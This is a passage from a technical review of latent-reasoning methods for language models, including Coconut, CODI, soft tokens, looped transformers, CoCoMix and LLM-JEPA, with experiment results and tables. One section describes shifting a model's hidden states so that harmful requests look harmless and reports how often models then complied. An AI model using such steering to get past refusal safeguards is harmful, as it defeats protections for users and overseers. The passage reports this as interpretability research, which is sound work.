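The proof also assumes that every node has its own token and that all embeddings are perpendicular to one another, so the vectors need at least as many entries as the vocabulary has tokens. GPT-2's vectors have far fewer. The model could use nearly perpendicular vectors instead, but then the nodes in a sum would interfere with one another.

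Zhu and colleagues next trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on ProsQA questions that take three or four steps, giving each node its own token. With continuous thoughts it solved nearly all of them. With written reasoning it solved about 75%, and a 12-layer model with written reasoning solved 83%. The two-layer model's attention followed the construction fairly closely. These are its average attention scores for links of different kinds as it produced each thought:

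| Links that start from | Thought 1 | Thought 2 | Thought 3 | Thought 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes not yet reachable | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| All reachable nodes | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| The newest reachable nodes | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| The newest nodes, on the correct path | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

The model gives almost no weight to links it can't use yet, as a breadth-first search would. But it gives increasing weight to the correct path, so its search is less even than the search in the proof.

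### Why training on one path can preserve several

Each training example shows only one correct path, so it isn't obvious why a model would learn to keep track of others. *Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on μ, a measure of how strongly a thought attends to links that start from nodes it contains. If μ is zero, the model doesn't use the graph. If μ is very large, nodes with many incoming links get most of the weight, leaving little for the others.

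In a simplified model, they showed that μ changes during training in proportion to a difference:

change in μ ∝ d − F(μ)

Here d is the number of links from already reached nodes to the correct next node. F(μ) is the average number of such links per node, weighted by the probability the model gives each node. Suppose the correct node has one such link and a wrong node has two. At first the model spreads its probability over the whole graph, where most nodes have none, so the average is below one and μ rises. As μ grows, the wrong node gains probability, which raises the average. Training stops raising μ when the average reaches one, while both nodes still have some probability. If the correct node had the most links, μ would keep growing and the model would put nearly all its probability on that node.

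The analysis assumes that the first layer has already learned to copy links and that all earlier thoughts are perfect superpositions. It also replaces the softmax in attention with a simpler linear rule. In an experiment with a normal two-layer transformer, a stand-in for μ rose for about 125 passes through the data and then leveled off, as the theory predicts. The model reached 96.2% accuracy. It also expanded its search correctly in third and fourth thoughts before it had been trained to produce more than two.

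Both papers therefore support the claim for small models trained from scratch on graphs. GPT-2 had already been trained to predict ordinary text before its Coconut training, and its 12 layers could allow it to learn a different solution.

### CODI: learning from the state just before the answer

Later tests compare Coconut with CODI, which Shen, Yan and colleagues developed at King's College London and the Alan Turing Institute (*CODI*, 2025). Like Coconut, CODI feeds hidden states back as inputs, but it first passes them through a small network. It trains one model on two tasks at once, rather than removing written steps in stages as Coconut does. The model acts as the teacher when it writes out a solution and then the answer, and as the student when it produces six continuous thoughts and then the answer.

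For Carmen's puzzles, the teacher's text is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, "The answer is: 70". The student has six thoughts in place of the equations. At the colon, both are about to produce 70, but only the teacher has the written steps to draw on. Training pushes the student's hidden states at the colon toward the teacher's in every layer:

penalty = α × teacher's text + β × student's answer + γ × distance between the states at the colon

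The first two terms are ordinary next-token losses, and α, β and γ are the weights on the three terms. The program blocks the third term from changing the teacher's states, so it changes only the student's. Shen and colleagues leave out the last equation, 30 + 40 = 70, because the teacher could copy 70 from it, and the teacher's state at the colon would then contain little information about the reasoning. No term compares individual thoughts with individual steps.

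With GPT-2, CODI scored 43.7% on GSM8k, almost the same as written reasoning at 44.1% and well above the 34.1% that Hao and colleagues reported for Coconut. Shen and colleagues suspect that Coconut loses some of what it has learned between training stages. CODI's continuous thoughts clearly help with arithmetic, so CODI is a good second model for testing what such thoughts do.

### The same pattern without feedback

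If feeding hidden states back produces the search, models that don't do this shouldn't show it. Aswal and colleagues repeated the forced readout on several versions of GPT-2:

| Model | Feeds hidden states back | Coconut's curriculum | Search pattern on ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pause tokens | No | Yes | Yes |
| Coconut, stages mixed | Yes | Altered | Reversed |
| CODI | Yes | No | Weak |
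| Written reasoning | No | No | No |

The pattern follows the curriculum more closely than it follows the feedback. This makes sense because the readout requires a model to continue a solution in words from partway through, which is what the curriculum trains it to do. Aswal and colleagues also found that nearly all the probability assigned to candidate categories went to those that lead to the answer. A parallel search would also have to keep some wrong candidates.

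*The Illusion of Superposition?* instead read out each thought by applying the output matrix directly to its hidden state. On five-step questions, the final answer already dominated before the first thought and stayed dominant. In written reasoning, the correct next step dominated until the end, when the answer did. This suggests that Coconut finds the answer while processing the question and then carries it through the thoughts. Removing the thoughts left GPT-2's accuracy unchanged at 99.0% and lowered the accuracy of three larger models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, by at most one percentage point.

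Aswal and colleagues' other measurements support the same conclusion. On ProsQA, copying the previous thought predicted the next one as well as any formula they fitted, although the vector should change at each step if it encodes a growing set of nodes. They also fed the model a different question, restored some of the hidden states from the original question, and measured how much this recovered the original answer. Restoring the states at the question's positions worked well, but restoring the thoughts had no effect.

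GPT-2 might solve ProsQA without thoughts in two ways. It could search inside its 12 layers, since no question takes more than six steps. Zhu and colleagues cite a proof that transformers can solve reachability without intermediate steps if their depth grows with the logarithm of the graph's size. The model could also partly guess from how many links lead to each candidate. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) found that ProsQA's graph generator gives correct candidates, on average, fewer incoming links than wrong ones. When Cheng and Zhang changed only these link counts, the accuracy of small models that answered directly or used pause tokens changed considerably.

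### Changing the thoughts on other tasks

Continuous thoughts can still matter, despite the ProsQA results. Removing them lowered CODI's accuracy on GSM8k from 41.8% to 25.6%, while its ProsQA score stayed at 80.0%. Aswal and colleagues also found that, on GSM8k, restoring the hidden states of all the thoughts recovered more of the original answer than restoring those of the question, in both Coconut and CODI. Even on ProsQA, they could change answers by greatly amplifying the parts of a thought to which the answer was most sensitive. They conclude that a thought's influence is a matter of degree. But they amplified those parts up to a hundredfold, which shows what a thought could do under extreme conditions and is weak evidence of its normal role.

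In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set one thought at a time to zero in Coconut and CODI models with up to four billion parameters. On GSM8k, this changed 10% to 20% or more of the answers in several models. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, it mostly changed under 10%. The most important thought was often in the middle. Most of the CommonsenseQA questions that a model could solve were solvable after the first few thoughts, while on GSM8k the number of solvable questions often kept growing up to the sixth thought.

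They also measured how changing one thought affected the answer read out at later thoughts. In written reasoning, each step mainly affected the next. In the latent models, the effect often skipped steps, and in Coconut it tended to jump from an early thought straight to the last. In Zhu and colleagues' construction, each thought expands the one before it, so effects should pass more from each thought to the next. These measurements come from arithmetic, though, so they don't directly test a search through a graph.

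Li and colleagues also studied yes-or-no questions on which a model gave both answers when sampled repeatedly. They scored each thought by the smaller of the two answers' probabilities, so a 60–40 split scores 0.40 and a 95–5 split scores 0.05. Scores were low from the start when they used the normal answer format, but much higher when they read the hidden state through a separate prompt, dropping only at the last thought. Whether the model seems to keep both answers open therefore depends on how researchers read the thought. Keeping two answers open is also much simpler than following several chains of reasoning.

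*Do Latent Tokens Think?* reaches the most negative conclusion, that Coconut's continuous thoughts are placeholders. One experiment swapped the reasoning between 1,000 questions from the knowledge test MMLU. Swapping written reasoning lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4%. Swapping continuous thoughts left accuracy almost the same (60.9% before, 61.0% after), although 17.9% of the answers changed. The thoughts therefore had some effect on the output but apparently carried no useful information about the question.

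In another experiment, they trained a classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones by a model's hidden states. They then shifted the states during the reasoning so that a harmful request looked harmless, and counted how often the model complied:

| Model | Shifting written steps | Shifting continuous thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 50.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 57.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.9% | 9.6% |
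| Falcon 3 7B | 11.9% | 0% |

Both experiments have the same weakness. The models had learned to use continuous thoughts only on ProntoQA, the true-or-false test about made-up categories. Solving ProntoQA doesn't require storing general knowledge or the harmfulness of a request in those thoughts, so the results don't show what continuous thoughts do on a task the model was trained on.

In the shortcut experiments, the researchers did train the model on the tasks they tested. For MMLU, they rearranged the training questions so that C was correct 75% of the time. On a balanced test, about 70% of the Coconut model's wrong answers were then C, up from about 30% with unbiased training. For HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, they added a long passage about the correct answer to each training question. The model then scored almost 100% on test questions with a passage about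 the correct answer, 13% on questions without an added passage, and nearly 0% when the passage was about a wrong answer.

Coconut can learn shortcuts, but so can most models trained on data like this, and the published results don't include a model trained the same way on written reasoning. The researchers point out that errors caused by the passages rose from 20% after the first pass through the data, when the model still reasoned in words, to nearly 100% after the second, when it began using continuous thoughts. But by then the model had also seen twice as much biased data.

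### Small models that do search

The results are quite different for models without pretraining. *The Illusion of Superposition?* also trained small transformers from scratch on a simplified ProsQA and then removed their thoughts:

| ProsQA accuracy | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With thoughts | 94.5% | 96.2% | 95.2% | 91.2% |
| Without thoughts | 13.8% | 16.0% | 53.0% | 34.1% |

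The two-layer model scored 13.8%, while random choice between the two candidates would score 50%, so it usually named neither. Some of the drop must therefore come from the unfamiliar format. But the thoughts in these models showed signs of superposition, dividing their weight between the correct next step and other possible ones. Wider vectors improved accuracy much more than extra layers did, which fits a theory in which one vector has to hold many nodes.

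The paper suggests that pretraining works against superposition because predicting the next token teaches a model to commit to one token in its last layers. One test used soft thinking on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Replacing a mixture of tokens with its most probable token barely changed the hidden states (cosine similarity 0.996). However, one token usually made up almost all of the mixture, so the replacement changed the input very little.

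Cheng and Zhang give the strongest reply to the skeptical studies. They trained five versions of a four-layer transformer from scratch on 400,000 problems like those in ProsQA. The training problems had routes of three to six links, and the test problems had routes of seven to 12. The two versions with continuous thoughts learned only from questions and answers, yet they did best on the longer routes. The version trained on written proofs did worst. The longer problems came from a different generator, so route length may not be the only reason the others failed.

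One of the two latent versions works much like Coconut. The other has a bottleneck because it can use the question while producing its six thoughts but must answer from the thoughts alone. To test for step-by-step search, Cheng and Zhang made pairs of problems that differed only in where two links led, which switched the correct answer. They then moved one thought from the model's run on the first problem into its run on the second. If the model were searching this way, a difference near the start of the route should affect early thoughts, and a difference further along should affect only later ones.

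The bottleneck version behaved this way. When eight-link routes differed at the fourth link, moving the right thought raised the share of answers that switched by up to 69.9 percentage points. Cheng and Zhang also traced the search to 8 of the model's 20 components. One attention head finds a link by its starting node and retrieves the node at the other end, much like the second layer in Zhu and colleagues' proof. But six thoughts were enough for routes of up to 12 links, so each thought must often cover more than one link.

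The search pattern was clearest in the model that had no other way to reach the answer. It was less clear in the version that works like Coconut, and absent with pause tokens. Coconut leaves the question available throughout, so a pretrained model can bypass its thoughts if it finds an easier solution.

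## Do continuous methods still help in larger models and in pretraining?

Coconut's main experiments fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model, on worked solutions. Researchers at FAIR and elsewhere have since tried larger models, training without worked solutions, and pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from ordinary text). Coconut's gains shrank in larger models. The methods that held up better use vectors during training or inside the network, but still let the model write its reasoning in words.

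### Coconut on larger models

Hao and colleagues also trained two Llama models on GSM8k, with one continuous thought per written step where GPT-2 had two:

| Model | Direct answer | Coconut | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 16.5% | 34.1% | 17.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.0% | 31.7% | 5.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 42.2% | 43.6% | 1.4 |

Hao and colleagues suggest that larger models have had so much training on language that the switch to vectors is harder for them. Larger models may also have less to gain, since the 8B model already solves 42% of the problems without any intermediate steps. The smaller number of thoughts could also explain part of the drop.

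The published results for the Llama models don't include a comparison with written reasoning, which is the more important one. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) compares several latent methods with written reasoning on GSM8K and finds that the latent methods fall further behind as the underlying model grows.

Larger models also seem to depend less on any single thought. When Li and colleagues set one thought to zero in Coconut and CODI models, far fewer answers changed in the stronger models than in the weaker ones. The stronger models might spread the computation over several thoughts, or do more of it while processing the question.

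### Learning without worked solutions

Coconut and CODI both learn from written solutions, so they need many of them and can't easily learn better reasoning than those solutions contain. Training Coconut also requires computing its thoughts one after another. In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, a project of FAIR and two universities, Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) tried to remove both limits with reinforcement learning. They write that Coconut's benefits appear confined to a benchmark designed for it.

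In reinforcement learning, a model tries each problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Written attempts differ because the model picks each token at random. Coconut produces its continuous thoughts without any random choice, so the same question always leads to the same thoughts, and there are no better and worse chains to compare and no probability to raise.

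Butt and colleagues get around this by adding noise. They start from the token mixtures of soft thinking and add random numbers to them:

next input = mixture + σ × noise

Here σ sets the amount of noise. Different attempts now take different routes, and each noisy input has a probability that the program can calculate:

log-probability = −‖noisy input − mixture‖² / (2σ²) + constant

The earlier near-tie between "left" and "right" gave the mixture (0.51, 0.49), with the weight of "left" first. Suppose σ is 0.3 and the noise turns the mixture into (0.71, 0.39) in a successful attempt and (0.31, 0.59) in a failed one. Leaving out the constant, both noisy inputs have a log-probability of −0.28. If training shifts the mixture to (0.60, 0.40), the log-probability of the successful input rises to −0.07 and that of the failed one drops to −0.67. The model has learned to give "left" more weight without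 being shown a solution.

The noise also solves the problem of slow training. Once the program has recorded the noisy inputs from an attempt, it can treat them as fixed during training and process the whole chain at once, as it does with text. Butt and colleagues trained chains of up to 512 steps this way, compared with six in Coconut, with almost no more computation than ordinary reinforcement learning.

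For each question, they sampled 32 attempts. A right answer earned 100 points, a wrong answer in the required format earned 10, and anything else earned nothing. Training compared each attempt's score with the average of the other 31.

### Better training, but ordinary tokens for the answer

Butt and colleagues trained a "soft" version, which uses real mixtures of tokens, and a "fuzzy" version, which sharpens the probabilities until nearly all the weight falls on one token. Each input to the fuzzy version is therefore almost an ordinary embedding plus noise.

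These results are on MATH-500, and every model reasoned in ordinary tokens during the test. The 3B models were trained on MATH problems and the 8B model on the easier GSM8K. "One try" means always taking the most probable token. "32 tries" means a problem counts as solved if any of 32 random attempts is right.

| Training | Llama 3B, one try | 32 tries | Llama 8B, one try | 32 tries | Qwen 3B, one try | 32 tries |
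|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 82.0% | 44.4% | 79.8% | 29.0% | 81.0% |
| Ordinary tokens | 49.1% | 78.7% | 20.2% | 45.4% | 59.0% | 83.6% |
| Fuzzy | 48.5% | 81.5% | 44.6% | 83.1% | 58.1% | 84.4% |
| Soft | 44.5% | 82.2% | 44.7% | 83.9% | 54.7% | 84.4% |

With one try, continuous training is at best equal to ordinary training in the two 3B models, and the soft version is over four points worse. With 32 tries, continuous training is slightly better. But the soft-trained Llama 3B solves barely more problems in 32 tries than the untrained model (82.2% against 82.0%). Its advantage over the ordinarily trained model is that it kept a variety of approaches that ordinary training reduced. However, a single random attempt by the soft-trained model succeeded only 38.9% of the time, compared with 47.8% after ordinary training.

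Llama 8B is the exception. Ordinary training on GSM8K barely changed its GSM8K score but more than halved its score on MATH-500, while continuous training caused no such drop. Butt and colleagues think ordinary training makes models overconfident. Ordinary training also lowered the probability all three models assigned to the right answers on ARC, a science test, whereas continuous training left it mostly unchanged.

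The models gained nothing from reasoning in vectors after training. After soft training on GSM8K, Llama 3B scored 77.2% on that test with ordinary tokens and 74.5% with soft ones. With 32 tries, the scores were 97.9% and 94.2%. Butt and colleagues therefore recommend training with continuous inputs and then using the model with ordinary tokens. *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025), from the same month, likewise uses mixtures mainly to widen exploration in training and then switches to ordinary tokens.

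These results only weakly support the idea that a vector helps by holding several lines of reasoning at once. Fuzzy inputs hold almost no mixture, yet fuzzy training worked about as well as soft training, and better in the two 3B models when they had one try. The noise probably matters more than the mixing. The amount of noise and where it is added also matter. Fuzzy training with about nine times the usual noise lowered Llama 3B's GSM8K score from 71.4% to 65.4%. Adding the noise to the final hidden state, the vector that Coconut feeds back, also left the model worse than before training.

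### CoCoMix: predicting features during pretraining

Hao and colleagues expected that outperforming written reasoning on all tasks would require pretraining in latent space. FAIR's *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (ICLR 2026) takes a step toward this with a method called CoCoMix. Its "concepts" are features of a hidden state, such as one that becomes active around website addresses, rather than sentences.

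The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few items from a long list. CoCoMix uses an existing one, trained on the small GPT-2, with 32,768 features of which it keeps the 32 strongest at each position. Training then works as follows:

1. GPT-2 reads the training text, and the autoencoder extracts features from its sixth layer.
2. For each feature, the program multiplies its strength by how much a slight change in it would affect GPT-2's loss on the next token. It selects the four features with the highest scores.
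3. The new model learns to predict those four from its own hidden state at the same position.
4. A small layer compresses the predicted features into one vector and inserts it after the token's hidden state. The remaining layers process both.

The training loss is the next-token loss plus 0.1 times the loss for predicting the features. After training, the model no longer needs GPT-2 because it predicts the features itself. It generates text one token at a time, like most language models.

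The team trained models with 69 million, 386 million and 1.38 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The largest reached the same loss as ordinary pretraining with 21.5% fewer tokens, a saving of about 43 billion. In shorter runs on 20 billion tokens, they also compared CoCoMix with distillation, in which the new model learns to match GPT-2's token probabilities. These are the average accuracies on five tests of common sense and science:

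| Parameters | Next-token training | Distillation | CoCoMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 million | 42.7% | 42.8% | 42.9% |
| 386 million | 46.8% | 47.0% | 47.5% |
| 1.38 billion | 48.7% | 49.1% | 49.7% |

The gains are consistent but small. In the largest model, three-fifths of the one-point gain comes from WinoGrande, a two-choice test on which the ordinary model scored 50.0%, no better than guessing. The more interesting result is that features from a 124-million-parameter model could help one eleven times larger. Distillation was less useful there, since a student model gains little from copying the predictions of a teacher it already outperforms.

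*LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* acknowledges that CoCoMix uses more computation per token than ordinary training, and this appears to outweigh the saving from training on fewer tokens. In the 1.38-billion-parameter model, the vectors enter after the sixth of 24 layers, so 18 layers process twice as many positions. By a rough count, the layers would do about a third more computation than in ordinary training, even with 21.5% fewer tokens. CoCoMix therefore looks worthwhile when text is scarce, but the experiments don't show that it beats ordinary training at equal computation.

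The team ran its ablations on the smallest model. Predicting the features without inserting them helped a little, inserting vectors without the prediction task barely helped, and doing both worked best. Choosing features by their effect on the next token instead of their strength alone made training 17.5% more data-efficient. Predicting GPT-2's whole hidden state, with squared error or similar penalties, worked less well than predicting selected features. The researchers suspect that a full hidden state contains a lot of noise.

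CoCoMix also beat pause tokens inserted at the same layer, which suggests that the vectors contribute more than extra computation. But this test also used only the 69-million-parameter model. The abstract of the 2025 version lists pause tokens among the methods that CoCoMix consistently outperforms, but the ICLR version omits them from that list.

### Running the same layers again

Recurrent-depth models, also called looped transformers, add hidden computation without adding thoughts to the sequence. They pass the vectors at each position through the same layers several times before choosing the next token. Raschka, a writer on language-model design, explains that Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026, sends its input through its stack of 22 layers twice. It performs 44 layers of computation but stores the parameters of only 22.

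The best-known example is Huginn, from Jonas Geiping and colleagues' *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). It has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on 800 billion tokens. The number of loops varied at random during training, so a user can choose how many to run. The model's scores on reasoning tests improve up to about 50 loops, at which point it uses as much computation as a model with 50 billion parameters, according to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026).

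This design avoids two of Coconut's difficulties. The model learns from ordinary text, so it needs no worked solutions, and during training each loop can process every position in a passage at once. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) adds that Coconut's thoughts make the sequence longer, while loops don't. Loops still take up memory, because attention stores separate results for each one. This memory use grows with the number of loops, as does the time needed for each token. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing the stored results between the two passes, which halved this memory but made the model worse.

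A loop adds depth to the computation for a single token, while a chain of written or continuous thoughts can in principle continue indefinitely. A looped model can still write out its reasoning.

### What looping is worth at equal computation

A looped model that runs its layers four times takes nearly four times as much compute to train on the same text, so it should be compared with an ordinary model trained with the same compute. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) reports that in earlier comparisons of this kind, looped models were consistently worse at predicting text and recalling facts but equaled or beat ordinary models on reasoning tests. That makes sense if storing facts requires parameters, while reasoning mostly requires consecutive operations.

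Large developers have looped their models' layers only a few times. Loopie, a model from July 2026 with 20 billion parameters, about two billion of them active for each token, runs its layers twice. In experiments with models trained on 250 billion tokens, *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) found that the second pass brought the largest gain relative to adding layers, and later passes brought less. Nanbeige's developers also settled on two passes. ByteDance's Ouro, with 2.6 billion parameters and 48 layers, uses four.

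Adding loops after training also has limits, and *Parcae* (2026) found that the benefit levels off predictably. Its models with 140 and 370 million parameters made the best use of a growing training budget when loops and data increased together, so at that scale looping was useful alongside more data but didn't replace it.

One of the leading commercial models may already use looping. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, September 2026) described a report that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in part of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI researchers responded that the company had limited the technique to keep the model's written reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, put the depth of Astra's computation "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Raschka considers looping highly likely but points out that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with additional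 ordinary layers. Astra still writes a chain of thought, so any loops it uses supplement its written reasoning.

### Latent against written reasoning in 2026

*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* proposes LOTUS, which has the most favorable results of any direct comparison. LOTUS addresses the lack of a target for each step in earlier latent methods. In a three-billion-parameter model, it matched written reasoning on GSM8K. Its reasoning phase was 2.5 times faster than written reasoning in bare equations and 6.9 times faster than written reasoning in full sentences.

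This is progress, since earlier latent methods fell behind at that size. But GSM8K tests grade-school math, and less time doesn't necessarily mean less computation, because a chip can finish sooner by doing more in parallel. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026), which is sympathetic to latent reasoning, argues that many methods change both the medium of reasoning and the amount of computation, so it's hard to tell which caused a gain. The large looped models don't resolve this, because their developers compared them with other architectures and not with written reasoning that used the same amount of computation.

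The choice of baseline also matters. *SLPO* (2026) is more optimistic about recent latent models, saying that they equal or beat written reasoning on standard benchmarks with much shorter chains. But it notes that reinforcement learning has moved written reasoning beyond imitating solutions, while most latent methods haven't made that step. It gives two reasons. Latent steps lack the probabilities that Butt and colleagues supplied by adding noise, and latent models usually take a fixed number of steps, so a reward can't teach them to think longer about harder problems.

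*SLPO* proposes a learned way of stopping and a substitute for the missing probability. Butt and colleagues used a simpler stopping method, in which their program tracks the most probable token at each step and ends the reasoning when those tokens spell out "The final answer is:". This works because their mixtures stay close to real words. It would be hard to apply to hidden states like Coconut's, which training never ties to any particular word.

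## Can a joint-embedding objective improve a language model?

Like CoCoMix, LLM-JEPA trains a language model to predict something besides the next token, here its own embedding of a second version of the same content. The idea comes from the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which LeCun proposed in a 2022 Meta technical report and which has worked well on images and video. LLM-JEPA has raised the accuracy of small models on several narrow tasks, in some cases by more than ten percentage points. However, the largest gains are on a test that penalizes harmless differences in form, and there is little evidence that the method helps in pretraining.

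### Predicting a vector instead of the missing data

Suppose a model has to learn from a photograph with one region hidden. It could try to fill in the missing pixels, but it would then have to guess details that nobody could predict, such as the position of each blade of grass. A JEPA predicts a vector that represents the region instead. Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, describe its three parts:

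- The context encoder turns the visible part of the photograph into vectors.
- The target encoder processes the whole photograph and produces a vector for the hidden region.
- The predictor receives the context encoder's vectors and the position of the region, and predicts the target encoder's vector.

The penalty is the squared distance between the predicted vector and the target vector, as in Base-LCM.

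The target is itself the output of a network, so the encoders can reduce the penalty by making the targets trivial. Take two photographs, one of a beach and one of a kitchen:

| Encoders | Beach: target | Prediction | Kitchen: target | Prediction | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | (1, 0) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0, 1) | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.05 |
| Collapsed | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |

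The collapsed encoders give every photograph the same vector. Their penalty is perfect, but their vectors carry no information. Researchers call this representational collapse.

The usual protection against collapse is to train only the context encoder and the predictor, while the target encoder slowly follows the context encoder. In Dinh and Vo's main experiments, each update sets the target encoder's parameters to 99.6% of their old values plus 0.4% of the context encoder's. Training therefore can't directly change a target to make it easier to predict. Collapse is less likely but still possible, because changes to the context encoder eventually reach the target encoder. Other methods push the vectors of different inputs apart, or add a penalty when the vectors vary too little.

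### Two views of the same content

LLM-JEPA applies the idea to pairs of texts that express the same thing in different forms, which its developers call views. One view might be the description "lines with 'dog' followed by a number", and the other the regular expression `.*dog.*[0-9].*`, a search pattern in which `.*` stands for any run of characters. The model learns to write the second from the first, as in ordinary fine-tuning, and also to predict the second one's embedding:

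penalty = next-token loss + λ × (1 − cosine similarity of the predicted and actual code embeddings)

The weight λ scales the second term. If the next-token loss is 0.30, the similarity is 0.8 and λ is 1, the total is 0.30 + 1 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.50.

Huang and colleagues use the language model itself for all three parts of the JEPA. A text's embedding is the last layer's hidden state at the text's final token. To make the prediction, they append up to four special tokens to the description and take the hidden state at the last one, so the model's own layers act as the predictor. With no special tokens, the prediction is the description's embedding, and the extra term directly pulls the embeddings of the two views together.

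LLM-JEPA has no slowly updated target encoder, so the next-token loss has to prevent collapse, much as SONAR's translation and denoising terms do. A model can't generate the right expression for each description if it gives all descriptions the same embedding.

The extra term roughly doubles the computation needed for training. It requires a second pass because the model must embed each view without seeing the other, whereas the expression's tokens attend to the description when the model learns to write the expression. Huang and colleagues put both views into that second pass and block attention between them. They also tried leaving the term out of a random 75% of training batches, which reduces the computation to 1.25 times that of ordinary training. With equal computation, that version reached 73.1% on the regular-expression test, compared with 64.0% when every batch included the term.

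LLM-JEPA is not a FAIR project, although LeCun was still Meta's chief AI scientist when it appeared, according to TechTalks' *LLM-JEPA combines the best of generative and predictive AI* (2025).

### Results by model and task

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned each model five times with each objective. NL-RX-SYNTH and NL-RX-TURK ask for regular expressions, and Spider asks for database queries. These are the average accuracies:

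| Test | Model | Next-token loss only | LLM-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL-RX-SYNTH | Llama 3.2 1B | 57.3% | 71.5% |
| NL-RX-SYNTH | Gemma 2 2B | 33.7% | 43.1% |
| NL-RX-SYNTH | OpenELM 1.1B (Apple) | 12.1% | 25.4% |
| NL-RX-SYNTH | OLMo 2 1B | 87.1% | 87.5% |
| NL-RX-TURK | Llama 3.2 1B | 22.5% | 30.9% |
| Spider | Llama 3.2 1B | 47.5% | 50.6% |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.2 1B | 32.4% | 36.4% |
| GSM8K | Qwen3 1.7B | 44.3% | 45.0% |
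| GSM8K | R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 13.9% | 15.0% |

LLM-JEPA scored higher in every comparison, but NL-RX-SYNTH is the only dataset on which all four original model families were compared. The gain was nearly zero for OLMo, which was already good at the task, and small for a larger, three-billion-parameter Llama, which rose from 74.6% to 77.2%.

The comparison slightly favors LLM-JEPA because Huang and colleagues chose the best of four learning rates for ordinary training, then tried 20 combinations of λ and the number of special tokens for LLM-JEPA and reported the best. This search doesn't explain the large gain for Llama 1B, though, since accuracy on NL-RX-SYNTH was 66.8% even with λ at 0.01.

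The choice of penalty matters more. Replacing cosine similarity with mean squared error made little difference (70.6% accuracy), but replacing it with a contrastive loss lowered accuracy to 34.4%, far below that of ordinary training. For OmniSONAR, a contrastive loss had worked better than squared error.

### Which mistakes the extra term corrects

NL-RX-SYNTH counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference expression character for character. In *ER-JEPA*, Pu, Fan and Lian (2026) retrained Llama 1B with each objective and sorted the errors. After ordinary training, the model got about 927 of the 2,000 test questions wrong, and 718 of these answers were too long. LLM-JEPA corrected 53% of the overlong answers but only 21% of those with the right length and the wrong content. Over 90% of its corrections were to length.

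Some of the extra length may be harmless. *Semantic Tube Prediction* (Huang, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) points out that some reference expressions end in `.*` and others in `.*.*`, although the two endings match the same lines. A model that uses a different ending from the reference fails the question even though its expression works. Pu and colleagues don't report how many of the overlong answers were equivalent to the reference, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain on this test reflects better understanding of the description. Spider is more informative because it runs each query and checks the result. The gain there was three points.

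This could also explain why, in one comparison, the two objectives reached nearly the same next-token loss during training, but accuracy was 52.0% with one and 71.1% with the other. A single extra token at the end of an answer barely changes the average loss but makes the whole answer wrong.

The extra term changes the embeddings. After LLM-JEPA training, multiplying a description's embedding by one fixed matrix approximates the embedding of its expression with an error of about 4. After ordinary fine-tuning, the error is about 3,000. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign of well-structured representations. But partly collapsed embeddings are also easy to predict, so the low error alone isn't evidence of quality.

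### Pretraining, and why the model still needs tokens

Huang and colleagues ran two pretraining tests. In the first, they trained Llama 1B from random parameters on NL-RX-SYNTH. The model didn't learn to end its answers reliably, so they accepted any answer that began with the correct expression. By this looser standard, LLM-JEPA raised accuracy from 54.4% to 60.6%.

The second test comes closer to real pretraining. The model learned from groups of five paraphrases, predicting the embedding of each from the one before. The researchers then fine-tuned it, without the extra term, to classify reviews. Using the term in pretraining raised accuracy from 56.6% to 57.8% on Rotten Tomatoes, which has two labels, and from 26.5% to 27.2% on Yelp, which has five. Random guessing would score 50% and 20%. The differences are statistically significant, but results this close to random guessing are weak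 evidence of how the objective would affect a capable model.

The embedding term can't replace the next-token loss. When Huang and colleagues removed that loss and kept the embedding term, Llama 1B produced only empty answers. Accuracy was 45.8% with the next-token loss at a tenth of its usual weight and 70.4% at full weight. The JEPA objective trains a model to predict vectors but not to choose words, so an LLM-JEPA model still generates text token by token.

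The need for paired views is a more serious obstacle to pretraining, since most text doesn't come with a second version. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) calls this the method's primary limitation. Huang and colleagues broadened the definition of paired views to include a question and its short answer, or a passage and its continuation. Llama 1B gained 1.5 points on the question-and-answer tasks and 1.1 on the continuation tasks.

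### The objection from alternative wordings

Dinh and Vo argue that predicting a single vector suits images much better than text. The area around a hidden patch of sky leaves little doubt about what the patch contains, but in "She put the ___ on the table", the missing word could be "cake", "keys" or many others. A squared-error penalty then favors predicting the average of the candidate words' vectors, the same problem Base-LCM had with whole sentences.

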